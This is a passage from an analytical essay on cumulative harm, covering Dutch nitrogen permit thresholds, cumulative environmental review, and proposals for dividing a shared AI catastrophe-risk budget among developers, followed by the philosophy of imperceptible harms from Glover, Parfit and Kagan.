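Permits now depend on a computer model called AERIUS, which calculates how much nitrogen a project will add to each protected area. The model treats any result below 0.005 moles per hectare a year as zero (Backes and Petersen, 2026, *Reflectie over de (juridische) noodzaak van flankerend beleid*). Many politicians want to raise this threshold. A motion in parliament called for at least 0.5 moles, which rounds to 1 (Boomsma, 2026, *Motie van het lid Boomsma c.s.*).

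Arthur Petersen, who advised the government, made the scientific case for a floor. He argued that no instrument can reliably detect an addition below about 10 moles, and that a floor of about 1 mole would be safe for many years. Below 1 mole, in his view, nobody can trace the nitrogen to a particular source. Such a floor would reflect what science can determine, unlike the old PAS threshold, which was a policy choice.

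The government asked the advisory division of the Council of State for its opinion, and the division replied that nitrogen is still present in amounts too small to measure and that a model can estimate it (Raad van State, 2025). Twice the emissions produce twice the deposit, even at very low levels, so leaving out small amounts always makes the total too low. The division also cited a 2020 expert committee, which had acknowledged that the model's uncertainty was far greater than 0.005 moles but still wanted the low floor, to stop many small additions from causing a large increase.

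Both sides have a point, because a total can be easier to estimate than its parts. Suppose 100 projects are each estimated to add 0.8 moles to the same spot, with a typical error of 0.8 moles. Any one estimate could be badly wrong, but if the errors are independent, the total is about 80 moles with a typical error of only 8. Under a floor of 1 mole, each project would count as zero, and so would the total. However, the errors would not cancel if the model overestimated all 100 projects or underestimated them all.

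The advisory division thought judges might treat the new floor as another policy threshold. If they did, the government would first have to assess the total nitrogen from all exempted projects, as the 2018 ruling requires. The division called the proposal legally vulnerable and said a threshold would be defensible only after a credible nature restoration programme was in place.

Supporters point out that in 2023 the Council of State allowed AERIUS to ignore deposits more than 25 kilometres from their source. Boomsma's motion calls this a comparable limit on what the model can reliably show. The advisory division replied that the uncertainties at long distances are of a different kind. A 2024 study by the research organisation TNO and the University of Amsterdam had found no basis in atmospheric science for any specific floor.

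The economic objection came from EIB, a research institute for the construction industry. Its *Advies Raad van State over ondergrens stikstof inconsistent en onvolledig* (2025) called the advice inconsistent and argued that it would hold back housing without helping nature. Exempting all housing projects could do harm even if blocking any one of them would bring no noticeable benefit. If housing as a whole adds very little nitrogen, the government could calculate that total and use it to defend an exemption.

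The cabinet promised in June 2026 to introduce a legally sound floor by the end of 2027, according to a letter from the Directoraat Generaal Landelijk Gebied en Stikstof (2026). In November it brought the date forward to 1 July 2027. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet wil kleine stikstofuitstoot eerder vergunningvrij ma* (2026) reports that the agriculture minister, Jaimi van Essen, wants emission targets in law and no increase in the numbers of goats, calves and beef cattle. He also wants to prevent many small projects from being approved one after another.

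Nieuwe Oogst's *Kabinet stelt drie voorwaarden voor invoering rekenkundige ondergrens* (2026) reports that by 20 November the cabinet had made the higher floor depend on three firm conditions. The last condition matters most for accumulation because it would limit the total, while the exemption applies to each project separately. Legal experts still fear that a court will reject the higher floor, but Van Essen expects his conditions to deal with the legal risks.

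### Delay, endless scope and the last arrival

The most common complaint about cumulative review is that it causes delay. The Utah railway needed thousands of pages of study and then spent more than three years in court after its approval. An agency that fears losing such a case has a reason to study every possible effect, however remote. Assessing a whole programme in advance can save much of this work, and the European court accepted that approach in principle. But if the joint assessment is wrong, all the approvals that relied on it are at risk together, as Dutch farmers and builders found.

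Cumulative review can also seem endless. A railway leads to drilling, drilling to refining, and refining to exhaust fumes in distant cities. The Habitats Directive keeps the task manageable because review starts from a particular protected area and covers what else affects it. Under *Seven County*, review starts from the project and leaves out separate projects. The American approach is simpler for officials, but it can leave a foreseeable harm out of every review if each agency considers it someone else's responsibility.

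The hardest complaint to answer is that these rules are unfair to newcomers. Existing sources produce nearly all the nitrogen in an overloaded Dutch nature area, yet a newcomer who would add a few grams may be refused a permit. Exempting newcomers does not solve this. In a debate recorded by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, one member objected that exempting small projects would increase pollution and make permits even harder to get for everyone above the exemption limit.

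California's courts have dealt with the opposite error, excusing a new source of harm because the problem is already so large. In *Kings County Farm Bureau v. City of Hanford* (1990), a city had approved a coal-fired power plant partly because its emissions were tiny compared with other emissions in the area. The court rejected this comparison because it would make each new source look less important as the air got worse. It asked instead whether any further pollution was significant, given how bad the air already was.

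In 2002 another California court struck down a state guideline that let officials ignore a project's contribution if conditions would be essentially the same without it. But the court also said that one additional molecule of pollution does not automatically make a project's effect significant, so officials still have to judge how large a contribution must be to count as significant.

Neither approach determines who should pollute less so that new projects can go ahead. The cumulative test shows only that the total is too high. A government can require existing polluters to cut back, or let newcomers pay them to do so, but it needs a separate rule for sharing the cost.

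### Telling a new AI system from an update

None of these laws was written to prevent AI catastrophes, so their tests apply to AI only by analogy. But an AI regulator would face the same problem of deciding what counts as one project. Companies change their models often, and they choose whether to call a change a new model, a new version or a minor update.

| Legal test | Question about an AI release | Reason to assess it with other releases |
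|---|---|---|
| Independent use (Los Angeles subway) | Would the company release it if nothing else followed? | It is mainly a step towards a more capable product |
| Commitment (Idaho road) | Would it make later steps hard to refuse or reverse? | The company will publish the model's weights, which it cannot recall |
| Overlap in time (gas pipeline) | Was the company already preparing the next change? | Several updates are in testing at once |
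| Equivalence (Madrid ring road) | Does the change do as much as a new model would? | Extra training lets a chatbot work unsupervised for days |

Suppose a company releases a chatbot in January. It adds web access in March and the ability to run computer code in May, then stops requiring human approval for each action in July. The chatbot was useful by itself, so it was reasonable to assess it alone in January. But the July update is dangerous mainly because of the March and May changes, so an assessor who looked only at that update would miss most of the risk. If the company had planned all four steps from the start, it should have submitted them together.

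A strict test of dependence could merge an AI company's entire history into a single project, because nearly every model builds on the one before. A regulator could avoid this problem by measuring changes from the last full assessment. For instance, it might require a new assessment once updates had together raised the estimated risk by 20 percent. If each update raised the risk by 5 percent, the fourth would trigger the assessment, whatever the company called it.

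Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose AI model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If officials judged each modification separately, a company could make two that each used 30 percent and stay below the threshold. Computing power is also only a rough guide to danger, since a modification that uses little of it can remove a model's safeguards.

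Even if a regulator correctly identified what counts as one system, a review of that system alone would leave out other developers' systems. Under the 1978 American definition of cumulative impact, a reviewer would also count other developers' existing models and any reasonably foreseeable releases. Nature reviews can be limited to effects on one protected area, but many AI catastrophes could start anywhere, so a regulator would have to limit the review by type of catastrophe and period instead.

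A recent change in Dutch law suggests how to treat an AI model that replaces an older one. Before December 2024, a farmer who replaced a barn could often avoid needing a permit by showing that the new barn would emit no more than the old one was allowed to. The Council of State ended this, so officials must now first consider the effects of the whole new project. The farmer can still seek credit for closing the old barn, but only later and under stricter conditions. *Problematiek rondom stikstof en PFAS* (Ministerie van Landbouw, Visserij, Voedselzekerheid en Natuur, 2026) reports that the same approach now applies to land-use plans.

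Similarly, an AI developer would have to assess the full risk of its new model, not just the difference from the last one. It could then claim credit for withdrawing the old model if people could no longer use it. A developer that had published the old model's weights could not make that claim, because copies would remain in use.

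## Dividing a shared AI risk budget among developers

Researchers have proposed several limits and budgets for AI risk, but none yet caps the combined risk from all developers. Each applies to something smaller, such as one decision, one company or one AI system.

Koessler and colleagues apply their limits to a company's decision to train or release a model. Setting the limit in advance prevents the company from looking at its estimate and then declaring it acceptable. They suggest counting harm over twelve months, although a group might take several years to develop a biological weapon. The limit does not restrict how many such decisions a company makes or how many companies make them.

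A risk budget could cover a whole company. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define "risk tolerance" as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, and think regulators should ideally set it. A developer could then divide this amount among different abilities. If it wanted better coding models, for example, it might allot more of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks and less to other risks.

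This approach adds up the risks within one company but does not divide society's tolerance for risk among several. One of the paper's examples sets the tolerance at a 10 percent chance each year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If five developers each ran that much risk, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one such incident would be 41 percent a year.

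Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum standards, which they call floors, and a shared way of testing whether a model has reached one. For misuse, they estimate the expected harm per year by multiplying the number of attempted attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm from a successful attack. They then adjust the estimate for how easily people can get the model. Compared with offering the model through the company's servers, publishing its weights raises the estimate and restricting it to approved customers lowers it.

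Their lowest floor for cyberattacks requires extra safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. They found too little evidence to set a floor for biological weapons.

By one set of illustrative figures, a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would add $1 billion of expected harm a year even if safeguards cut its exposure to about 1.5 percent of the level under public access. Five such models from different companies could add $5 billion. To keep the total at $1 billion, each company would have to cut exposure to about 0.3 percent of that level. The total would be lower if the same attackers switched between models, but the floors do not cap it in either case.

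*CENTRY* covers the least, since it divides a budget among the parts of one AI system and leaves out interactions between systems. However, it estimates throughout the system's life how much of the budget is being used, while most proposals rely on assessments at particular moments. It also treats the sum of the parts' risks as approximate, so the budget has to leave room for error. A budget for the whole industry would need both ongoing estimates and a margin for error.

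### The 200 releases under a limit of 1 in 1,000

Suppose the public accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe over the decade. If a 1 in a million chance counts as one unit of risk, the budget is 1,000 units. Five developers making 200 releases between them could use 5 units for each release. The releases in the original example carried 100 units each, so the developers would have to make each release 20 times safer or make only ten in total.

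| Developers | Releases a year by each | Releases in the decade | Units per developer | Units per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 200 | 200 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 240 | 167 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 8 | 400 | 200 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 480 | 167 | 2.1 |

If only one of the five developers doubles its pace, a fixed limit of 5 units per release lets the total rise to 1,200 units, which exceeds the budget. If the regulator instead gives each developer a fixed share of 200 units, the total stays at 1,000. The faster developer then has to halve the risk of each of its releases, while the other four don't have to change anything.

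At the time of each release, the regulator should subtract from the developer's share of the budget all the risk that the release will add during the rest of the decade, as with the dose commitment in radiation protection.

### Five rules for dividing the budget

Equal shares require the least information. Each developer gets 200 units, and small or careful companies gain most because they may not need them all. But a developer could increase its allocation by splitting into two companies, which would raise the number of shares to six and give it 333 units instead of 200. To prevent this, the regulator would have to give a single share to all companies under common ownership.

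Whoever divides the budget would also have to decide what happens to unused units. If they expire, a careful developer lowers the total risk. If the developer can sell them, another company takes the risk instead, much as a traveller who gives up a flight frees the airline's emissions permits for another firm to use.

Dividing the budget by past activity favours established companies and might persuade the largest ones to take part. If one developer had made 80 of the last 240 releases and four others had made 40 each, the largest would get 333 units and the others 167 each. The European Union's carbon market similarly gave existing polluters most of their permits for free when it began in 2005. Many power companies then charged customers as if they had paid for the permits, and made large profits.

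This rule rewards companies for having released models quickly. If developers expect it, they have a reason to release more before the regulator starts counting. A new company would get no share of the budget, however safe its models were.

Shares could instead reflect expected public benefit, which would favour a company whose models help discover medicines or repair insecure software. Campos and colleagues recommend something similar within a single company, which would consider an ability's expected benefits when deciding how much risk to allow for it. If shares were divided between companies this way, however, every developer would have a reason to exaggerate the benefits of its models. Koessler and colleagues describe a method from maritime regulation that uses company revenues to measure benefits, but point out that revenue would not reflect many benefits of AI, such as fundamental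 scientific advances.

A model's benefits, like its risks, depend on the baseline used to measure them. If five models could each discover the same medicine, all five developers could claim the benefit, but a regulator should count it only once.

An auction would raise money for the public and reward developers that can reduce risk cheaply. If each unit of risk cost $10 million, a developer that spent $60 million to cut a release from 20 units to 5 would spend $150 million less on units. But the richest companies would have an advantage, and a profitable release is not necessarily good for the public. A company might also buy units to keep competitors out, unless the regulator limited how many it could hold.

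An auction could also increase the total risk if developers measure risk badly. Suppose one developer estimates its risks correctly and another underestimates them by a factor of ten. The second can afford to bid more for each unit because it believes it needs fewer of them. If it outbids the first for 100 units, it will add 1,000 units of risk instead of 100, so the true total will be 900 units higher. Letting developers trade their shares would have the same effect.

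The last rule sets no shares and charges developers for every unit. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people, and the regulator values preventing a death at $6 million, the figure in Adler's polluter example. The expected harm from one unit is then $6 million. A release with 5 units would cost its developer $30 million, and one with 100 units $600 million.

A charge favours companies with safe models and gives every developer a reason to reduce risk further, even if its risk is already low. It also doesn't block releases whose benefits far exceed their expected harm. In 1974 Martin Weitzman showed that a price tends to work better than a fixed quantity when each extra unit does about the same harm and the cost of reducing it is uncertain. Catastrophic risk fits that description because expected harm rises in proportion to the probability of a catastrophe.

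But developers could keep paying. If every release in the original example earned its developer $1 billion, developers would pay $600 million for each of the 200 releases and go ahead, and the total risk would be 20 times the budget. The regulator could raise the price whenever developers used units too quickly, but it could not undo the risks they had already taken.

Compulsory insurance is another way to charge for risk, and insurers would have a financial reason to inspect their customers. But they could not cover the whole $6 trillion harm in this example. If a developer's insurance paid at most $100 billion, a fair premium for a release with 100 units would be $10 million, a sixtieth of the full charge. Insurers also usually base premiums on past claims, and there have been no AI catastrophes.

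The US Price-Anderson Act partly solves a similar problem for nuclear power. If an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers, the operators of other reactors must contribute. A shared fund like this would give AI developers a reason to watch one another, but it would be far too small to cover the worst catastrophes.

Until developers can measure risk much better, equal shares that they cannot sell look like the safest of these rules. This rule requires no forecast of benefits and does not move units towards the company with the most optimistic estimates. The regulator could also charge for each unit used, so that developers would save money by staying below their share.

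### A reserve for newcomers and unknown risks

A regulator that gives away all 1,000 units has nothing left for a company that enters later. Suppose it keeps 100 units for newcomers and 200 for risks that nobody has identified. The five original developers then have 140 units each, or 3.5 per release.

A sixth developer that arrives halfway through the decade and makes 20 releases would need 70 units at the same limit, which the reserve covers. Two such developers would need 140, so the regulator would have to reduce everyone's remaining allowance or give each newcomer less. Telling developers this in advance would prevent complaints that the regulator had broken a promise.

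The 200 units reserved for unknown risks would be enough if all the other estimates were 25 percent too low, including any error from AI systems making one another more dangerous. If the estimates were ten times too low, the true total could reach 8,000 units, far more than a reserve of this kind could cover.

Near the end of the decade, the regulator could safely distribute any units that newcomers had not used. It should never distribute the reserve for unknown risks, because a decade without a catastrophe would not show that those risks had not existed.

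### Can anyone measure a risk of 5 in a million?

The main objection to a risk budget is that nobody can measure or audit such small probabilities. Developers would need about 600,000 releases without a catastrophe to show from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the average risk per release is below 5 in a million. At 20 releases a year, that would take 30,000 years.

Estimates must therefore come from models of how a catastrophe might happen and from expert judgement. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that for rare or new kinds of catastrophe, such estimates may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. If the true risk could be anywhere from a tenth to ten times the estimate, 200 releases estimated at 5 units each could carry a total risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100.

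Developers would also benefit from low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to ask different assessors about different steps towards a disaster. For a biological attack, one group might estimate the chance that attackers obtain a pathogen and another the chance that they manage to release it. An assessor who sees only one step will find it harder to steer the final figure. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers.

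Even honest mistakes could use up most of the budget. Suppose 100 proposed releases carry 1 unit of risk each and another 100 carry 50 units each. If an assessment passes all the low-risk releases and mistakenly passes one in ten of the high-risk ones, the approved releases carry 600 units in total, 500 of which come from the ten mistakes.

One reply is to regulate model abilities, which are easier to measure than risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits mainly to decide which abilities should trigger extra safeguards, and then relying on tests of those abilities. Campos and colleagues pair each ability with a safeguard. In an invented example, a model that scores 60 percent on a hacking test must have a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent. A developer that cannot provide the safeguard must stop development until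 it can.

Tests like these are easier to audit, but someone still has to judge how a test score relates to the chance of a catastrophe. They can also be less robust than they seem. Anterola and colleagues want to prevent a single lucky attempt from triggering their cyberattack floor, so they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the method they chose, one success in any number of attempts puts it above zero.

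Limits on abilities also don't cap the number of models, so a shared budget would need to cap releases too. If experts were confident that a release with certain safeguards carried at most 20 units of risk, the budget would allow 50 releases in the decade, or one a year for each of the five developers. Anyone can count public releases. Developers might respond by making each release a bigger jump in ability. They might also use powerful models internally without releasing them, so the count would have to include major internal models. It should exclude updates that only fix safety faults.

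Raman and colleagues also recommend wide safety margins. A regulator that thought estimates might be ten times too low could divide 100 units instead of 1,000, leaving half a unit per release. This would protect the public if the error were no larger than tenfold. But it would also block some safe releases and give developers an even stronger reason to report low figures.

Even with these replies, a budget remains imprecise. No regulator could tell a release with 4.2 units from one with 5, and a rule that depended on the difference would be mostly symbolic. But risk is just as hard to measure under a limit on each release, and such a limit does not control the total.

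### Proposals for joint limits in 2026

Developers have discussed a shared limit on how capable their models become. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss, the logarithm of perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76.

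Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, supported the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

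Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to using it as a limit. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so the scores are not comparable. Loss also leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but the Rupture Brief reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

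OpenAI's history suggests that AI could keep improving under a cap on perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's published scores show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so most of the progress between them came from later training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight models at a fixed perplexity improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

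A better measure of capability could fix these faults but still not limit the total risk. A shared ceiling would stop companies from using each other's latest models to justify ever more dangerous ones. But if each model at the ceiling carried 5 units of risk, 400 models would use twice the budget. Raising the ceiling would add risk too. Ten increases, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance that inadequate safeguards led to a catastrophe, would together carry about a 1 percent chance of one. To limit the total, the proposal would need an estimate of the risk at each ceiling, a cap on the number of models, and outside inspectors. Kaplan's reply does raise the possibility of evaluators working inside the companies.

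Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no common limit on risk. Shared alerts could improve risk estimates by revealing near misses. To control total risk, the Paris Call would need a numerical limit, a rule for dividing it among developers and many more participants, since the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

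Developers who divide a budget among themselves may also face antitrust claims. American law is especially strict about competitors who agree to restrict output, and a deal to share out 200 releases could look like such an agreement. In September, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

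Under Pachocki's plan, as Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt the common limits individually. That may be legally safer than a joint agreement, but each company could abandon the limits later. A law that set the total risk budget and let a regulator divide it would be legally safer still and would make the limits harder to abandon, but it would bind only developers in that regulator's jurisdiction.

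## Whether tiny or imperceptible effects count morally

A risk budget gives every contribution some weight, however small, but in everyday moral thinking people often give tiny contributions none. A company might admit that its product makes fabricated news slightly harder to spot, or that its next model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, and still say that something so small can't make its conduct wrong. Philosophers have argued about this defense since the 1970s, mostly using examples about food, water, pain and shopping.

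### Stolen beans and trapped miners

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) distinguishes the excuse that someone else would do the same thing from the excuse that one act has no significant effect. His best-known example is about effects too small to notice. As Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells it, bandits tie up the people of a village, and each bandit eats one villager's lunch.

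A week later the bandits return with some moral qualms. They realise that each lunch has 100 beans, and that nobody would notice one missing bean. So each of the 100 bandits takes one bean from every plate. The villagers lose their whole lunch again, although no bandit has taken a noticeable amount from any of them.

Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of a noticeable one. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes, calls this his Principle of Divisibility. If it takes 100 acts to cause a detectable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. A bandit who takes one bean from each of 100 plates has done as much harm as one who steals a whole lunch. Spiekermann's *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (2014) finds Glover's argument for the principle rather weak because it consists mainly of pointing out how unpalatable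 rejecting the principle would be.

Dividing a total among those who produced it can also give the wrong answer. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, makes this the first of his "five mistakes in moral mathematics". He imagines 100 miners trapped by rising flood water. Four people are on their way to save them all by standing on a platform that raises a lift. A fifth could either join them or go elsewhere and save ten other lives. If all five go to the platform, each person's share of the rescue is 20 lives, which looks better than saving ten. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so by joining them the fifth person would let ten people die without saving anyone else.

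A person's share can also understate the difference they make. Suppose only four people are available, all four are needed, and one of them could save 50 people elsewhere. That person's share of the miners' rescue is only 25 lives, but leaving would save 50 people and let 100 die. Parfit instead compares what happens if a person acts with what would otherwise have happened. By this measure, the fifth rescuer adds nothing at the platform, while each of the four necessary rescuers saves 100 lives. These figures do not have to add up to the number of miners, because they are meant to help each person decide what to do.

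### Two gunmen and one vote

Comparing outcomes in this way causes problems when a harm is overdetermined. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. The second mistake Parfit identifies is considering only the effects of each act by itself, which implies that neither gunman did anything wrong. He proposes instead that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act alone makes no difference.

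This proposal needs a way to tell who belongs to the set. Parfit chooses the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. That group includes both gunmen but not the dancer Fred Astaire, Parfit's example of an uninvolved person. But there may be several smallest groups. If five people stand on a platform that needs only four, any two of them could have stopped the rescue by staying away.

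Björn Petersson argued in 2004 that each gunman belongs to the group because his own shot has a causal connection to the death, even though the death did not depend on it. On this reading, the second mistake is not about mere participation, and Parfit's principle does not condemn people just for being members of a group. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) raises a more practical worry. Even if a group has a duty to act differently, it is unclear whether each member inherits that duty, or what a member should do if it conflicts with their other duties.

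The third mistake is to ignore very small chances when the stakes are high or people take the chance very often, as with Parfit's reactor components. His other example is a US presidential election in which one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the result. The country had about 200 million people when he wrote, so if the better candidate's victory would be worth $100 to the average American, it would be worth $20 billion in total. One vote for that candidate would then have an expected benefit of $200, which makes voting worthwhile unless the time and trouble outweigh that benefit.

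### Drops of water and harmless torturers

The last two mistakes Parfit describes are ignoring effects on large numbers of people because the effect on each person is very small, or because nobody could notice it. In a case he adapts from Glover, a thousand wounded men are lying in a desert in intense pain from thirst, and a thousand other people each have a pint of water. The people with water can pour it into a cart that will take it to the men, who will share it equally. Each pint adds a thousandth of a pint, or about half a millilitre, to each man's share.

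Parfit assumes that once 100 people have contributed, no man would notice half a millilitre more. If unnoticeable benefits don't matter, the other 900 have no reason to pour in their water, and the men get a tenth of what they could have had. Parfit thinks it is clear that all 900 should contribute.

His darker example starts with a thousand torturers who each have one victim. Each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but together they cause severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. If each turn adds a thousandth of the pain, a torturer who adds that much to each of a thousand victims inflicts the same total as he used to inflict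 on one.

Parfit argues against the objection that a pain has not become worse if the person feeling it cannot tell the difference. If no unnoticeable change in pain is real, the wounded men's pain is as bad with 101 pints in the cart as with 100, as bad with 102 as with 101, and so on up to 1,000. Drinking a whole pint would then relieve a man's thirst no more than drinking a tenth of one, which is absurd.

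One response is to accept that pain can change without anyone noticing. Parfit prefers this, because he thinks people can make very small mistakes about how much they mind a pain. The other is to deny that "at least as bad as" is transitive, so that the comparisons cannot be chained together from 100 pints to 1,000. But someone who denies this must still accept that many acts can together make a pain much worse even though none does so alone. Parfit therefore thinks the torturers act wrongly on either view.

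The two explanations may lead to different conclusions about a person who acts alone. Suppose only one torturer comes to work, and natural causes have already put the victims in as much pain as 500 turns of the switch would. He presses his button once. Parfit is inclined to think this is wrong, but he knows many people who disagree. In 1984 he preferred to explain the wrongness of the original torture by what the group does together, because more people would accept that explanation.

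Some tiny effects raise no problem of imperceptibility. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus might delay a thousand other people by two seconds each. Each delay is trivial but real, and the delays add up to 33 minutes. If the commuter saves ten minutes by driving, other people lose more than three times as much time as the commuter saves. Parfit thinks people overlook such harms because common-sense morality developed in small communities, where anyone who did a lot of harm left somebody with a serious complaint.

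### Parfit's change of mind

Four years later, Parfit decided that he had made a mistake too. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) argues that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. The effects of single acts are enough, as long as we judge an act by what the agent had reason to believe.

If neither gunman knew about the other, each had good reason to think his shot would kill a man who would otherwise live. Each therefore acted wrongly, even though the man would have died anyway. If the gunmen agreed beforehand to shoot, each acted wrongly by making it likely that the other would shoot. The hardest case is when they had no agreement but each was certain the other would fire. Parfit then has to look at their motives, and says only that they may deserve blame, depending on the details.

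Parfit also returns to the lone torturer, now a torturer's innocent nephew visiting from the country. The machines are already half primed. The uncle says that lightning caused this, but other torturers may have done it. Pressing the button has the same effect on the victims whichever is true, so Parfit thinks the moral objection is the same.

Parfit's notes for a missing section add that the appeal to groups still depends on the effects of individual acts. To decide who belongs to a harmful group, we need to know whose acts have some real effect. To decide how strong a member's reason to stop is, we need to know how much difference stopping would make. A person's share of the total is a good guide to that difference only when the average and marginal effects are the same, as they are for the 100 news products if damage grows in proportion to their number.

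Thinking about the group may still help psychologically, because it is hard to feel strongly about tiny effects on many people. Parfit suggests imagining a case in which the same harm is concentrated. Suppose each of 100 companies costs each of 100 towns $1 million. The people running each company could imagine that it had instead cost a single town $100 million, while each of the other companies did the same to a different town. Every town loses $100 million in both versions, and Parfit holds that each company's conduct is equally bad in both.

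### Counting risk instead of pain

In *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, written before Parfit's draft, Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit that people should not ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people. But she questions three of his claims: that pain can become worse without anyone noticing, that the total effect of a torturer's act explains why it is wrong, and that accepting imperceptible harms makes the explanation simple.

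She mainly disputes the claim of simplicity. If people can be mistaken about their own pain, she argues, there is no fixed standard for checking whether comparisons of pain are transitive. Parfit's account also requires someone to know which acts belong to a harmful set, and often no one does. She reports that about 400,000 American servicemen were exposed to fallout from nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962, but that courts had awarded benefits to only ten. The others struggled to prove that all the exposures needed to cause their injuries had taken place.

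Shrader-Frechette recommends asking whether an act raised the probability of harm. This works well for radiation because, under the linear model, even a dose too small to feel slightly raises the chance of fatal cancer. The seemingly imperceptible harm is therefore a small chance of a very noticeable one. Parfit himself treats this sort of case as uncontroversial, since a cancer is perceptible even if its cause is not.

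She also complains that torturers and men dying of thirst are unrealistic examples. This is partly unfair, because Parfit also discusses overfishing, traffic and car exhaust. And her alternative does not solve the puzzle that most interested him. When the only harm is pain, and one more turn of the switch never makes a noticeable difference, it is unclear what the turn would make more likely.

### One purchase in 25

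Kagan tries to answer that question by arguing that every such case contains hidden triggers, acts that set off a noticeable change. His main example is buying a chicken from a supermarket. He assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than its buyer enjoys eating it. The butcher does not react to each sale, but orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have been sold. Most purchases therefore change nothing, while a few lead to the suffering of 25 more chickens. A shopper who does not know the current count has a 1 in 25 chance of making that difference:

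1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

The size of the crate does not change the average effect of a purchase. If the butcher ordered 100 chickens after every 100 sales, instead of 25 after every 25, each purchase would be a quarter as likely to trigger an order, but the order would be four times as large. So a shopper who knows nothing about the butcher's system can still expect each purchase to cause one chicken's worth of suffering on average.

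Kagan then clarifies that a purchase changes the butcher's order only if the day's total is a multiple of 25, whatever the customer's place in the queue. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher orders two crates, and would still order two if any one of them, including the 25th, had stayed away. If exactly 75 people buy chickens, the butcher orders three crates, but would have ordered two if any one of them had stayed away. The chance that the total is a multiple of 25 is still 1 in 25, so the answer is still one chicken.

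The argument depends on the buyer not knowing how many chickens other people will buy. Kagan imagines a call from the "Friends of Chicken Consumption", who prove that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. One more purchase would then have no effect on the butcher's order, and Kagan accepts that it would do no harm, leaving aside effects such as encouraging other people to eat chicken.

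### Slack in the system

Real shoppers never get that phone call, but they may know something about how shops and farms work. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, Budolfson (2018) rejects replies by Kagan, Parfit and others that rely on expected effects. He argues that the supply-chain buffers mentioned earlier can make the effect of one purchase much smaller than the average effect.

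How much this matters depends on how predictable other people are. Suppose the number of chickens other customers buy follows a bell curve, and the butcher orders a crate at every multiple of 25.

| Standard deviation of other customers' purchases | Expected effect if they average 112 | Expected effect if they average 124 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0014 chickens | 3.3 chickens |
| 10 | 0.92 chickens | 1.08 chickens |
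| 25 | 1.00 chicken | 1.00 chicken |

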